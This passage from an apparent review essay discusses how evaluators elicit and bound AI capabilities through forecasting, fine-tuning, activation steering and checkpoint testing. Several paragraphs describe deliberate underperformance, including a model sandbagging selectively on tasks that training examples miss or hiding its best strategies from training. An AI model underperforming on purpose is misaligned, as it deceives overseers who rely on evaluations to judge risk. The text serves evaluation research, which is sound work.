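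Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, Snell and colleagues predicted the true point to within 0.1 on all four benchmarks. On two of them, the earliest model to succeed under ordinary prompting had used about four times as much computing power as the models behind the forecast. On the other two, it had used about twice as much. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve difficult programming problems at around 325 billion parameters. The three Llama 2 models they used solved almost none of these problems, and the series had no larger model on which to test the prediction.

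Light fine-tuning has roughly the same effect on these language models as overprompting has on the diffusion models that draw circles. This effect is closer to the gradual account of the circles than the sudden one, because strengthening the intervention lets even weaker models succeed. But a few hundred examples might also teach a model part of the task, which asking for a bluer circle can't do. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning surfaces an existing ability or speeds up a change that was coming anyway.

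*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the firmer position that no amount of later training can elicit an ability that pretraining didn't provide. It describes a model that matched o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and argues that the examples taught the model only to format reasoning it could already do.

The first part is plausible because so little data was involved, although 1,000 long worked solutions contain far more information than 1,000 multiple-choice answers. The conclusion is almost true by definition if "elicit" means bringing out what is already there. But later training could still create abilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues expect very large fine-tuning runs to do so. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a light fine-tuning test of a pretrained model to show what the same model could do after extensive further training.

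Internal measurements may also give early warning that a capability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined checkpoints of small Pythia language models as they learned to continue repeated sequences, an ability that depends on attention heads that look back at the previous token. At one early checkpoint, the score for these heads had already risen to about ten times its baseline, but the models could barely copy. By the next checkpoint examined, their ability to copy had jumped.

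This falls short of finding a hidden capability. The early heads are only one component of the ability, and the component that does the copying had barely started to form, so there may have been nothing for an intervention to reveal. The method also requires researchers to know the mechanism in advance, as they do for copying but not for planning a cyberattack. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models gained an ability earlier on average, but timing also depends on the random seed, so a schedule learned from one training run may not apply to the next.

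### When elicitation can set an upper bound

An evaluator who treats a test result as an upper bound has to argue that nothing in deployment will bring out more than the test did. For misuse by people, this largely means comparing the testers' skill and effort with the attackers'. If a team of paid experts spends months trying to get dangerous help from a model, and has the same published techniques as likely attackers, its best result is a reasonable upper bound on what those attackers could do. The bound becomes less reliable as techniques improve, so the developer has to repeat the test. Repeating it helps little once the weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

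The dispute over whether an intervention reveals an ability or supplies it matters much less here, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous either way if attackers can fine-tune the model. Che and colleagues (2025), whose argument Le and colleagues adopt, favour testing models by changing their weights or activations. Prompts show only the abilities a model displays in response, while these changes give a more cautious estimate of what it could do.

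Deliberate underperformance is harder to bound. Fine-tuning can remove it only if the model also holds back on the training examples, and a model might hold back on only a few strategically valuable tasks that the examples don't cover. The password-lock results are encouraging because unlocking spread readily between subjects, but training on a subject outside the original lock worked poorly. A model that sandbagged selectively would also risk detection, since an isolated weakness in an otherwise strong model looks odd.

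The training must also penalise underperformance. If the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do, a model that copies them perfectly still underperforms. Graders who can't tell excellent work from adequate work create the same problem for reinforcement learning. Even with a good training signal, training can only reinforce good answers that the model produces, so a model that avoided its best strategies might never reveal them.

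There is a case for optimism because "stop holding back" is a simple change, and training usually makes simple changes quickly. The results from locked models fit this argument well. But researchers can check a method only up to a level of performance they already know how to reach. For a locked model, that level is its score with the password. Researchers would have no such level to check against if a model had an ability that nobody had ever seen it use.

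For tasks that experts can demonstrate and grade, fine-tuning the model and adding a safety margin to its score gives a fairly credible upper bound on what it can do. Where the model may already be better than the people testing it, the score is still only a lower bound, however thorough the testing.

### Testing checkpoints from the inside

The circle results suggest that developers should apply interventions throughout training instead of waiting for the finished model. Developers may start using a model internally before release, and they need to protect its weights from theft as soon as it could be dangerous. An ordinary test that detects an ability late could affect both decisions. Activation methods also reduce the computation needed for repeated testing. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues' steering vector has 3,584 numbers, compared with about 10 million trained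 parameters for their fine-tuning baseline.

Developers can test checkpoints even on complex tasks. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested nine checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on fixing problems in real software. All nine came from before the training that normally turns a model into a usable assistant. The tests were meant to track progress and identify which behaviours improve, but a developer could use the same checkpoints to look for dangerous abilities.

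The main argument against routinely testing every checkpoint with interventions is that a thorough test of the finished model may be enough to decide on release. Even in the circle runs where the ordinary prompt never worked, overprompting still succeeded later in training, so a late test with stronger requests would have found the ability. Testing every checkpoint also increases the number of false alarms, because each intervention might supply the ability it was meant to reveal. And the evidence that interventions work before prompts do is a thin basis for such an expensive requirement, since it comes mainly from small image models and from language models on ordinary benchmarks, where fine-tuning may have taught part of the task.

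Internal access to the finished model is easier to justify. Without it, an evaluator can't fine-tune or steer the model, and prompts alone make it too easy for the model to hold back. Outside reviewers often have even less access. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, worked from a written report. Checkpoint tests seem most worthwhile at a few decision points, such as before a model's first internal use, and for abilities where an earlier finished model came close to a threshold.

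Published advice on elicitation focuses more on which method to use than on when in training to use it. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all announced plans to use it in their evaluations. The 2026 results support using activation methods alongside fine-tuning but not in place of it, since the two usually succeed on the same models and both failed on the defended one. Activation methods need less data and can act as a check on fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues advise first testing the elicitation method on a model with a known hidden ability. An evaluator who has done this can at least report how much the method recovers when a model does have a hidden ability.
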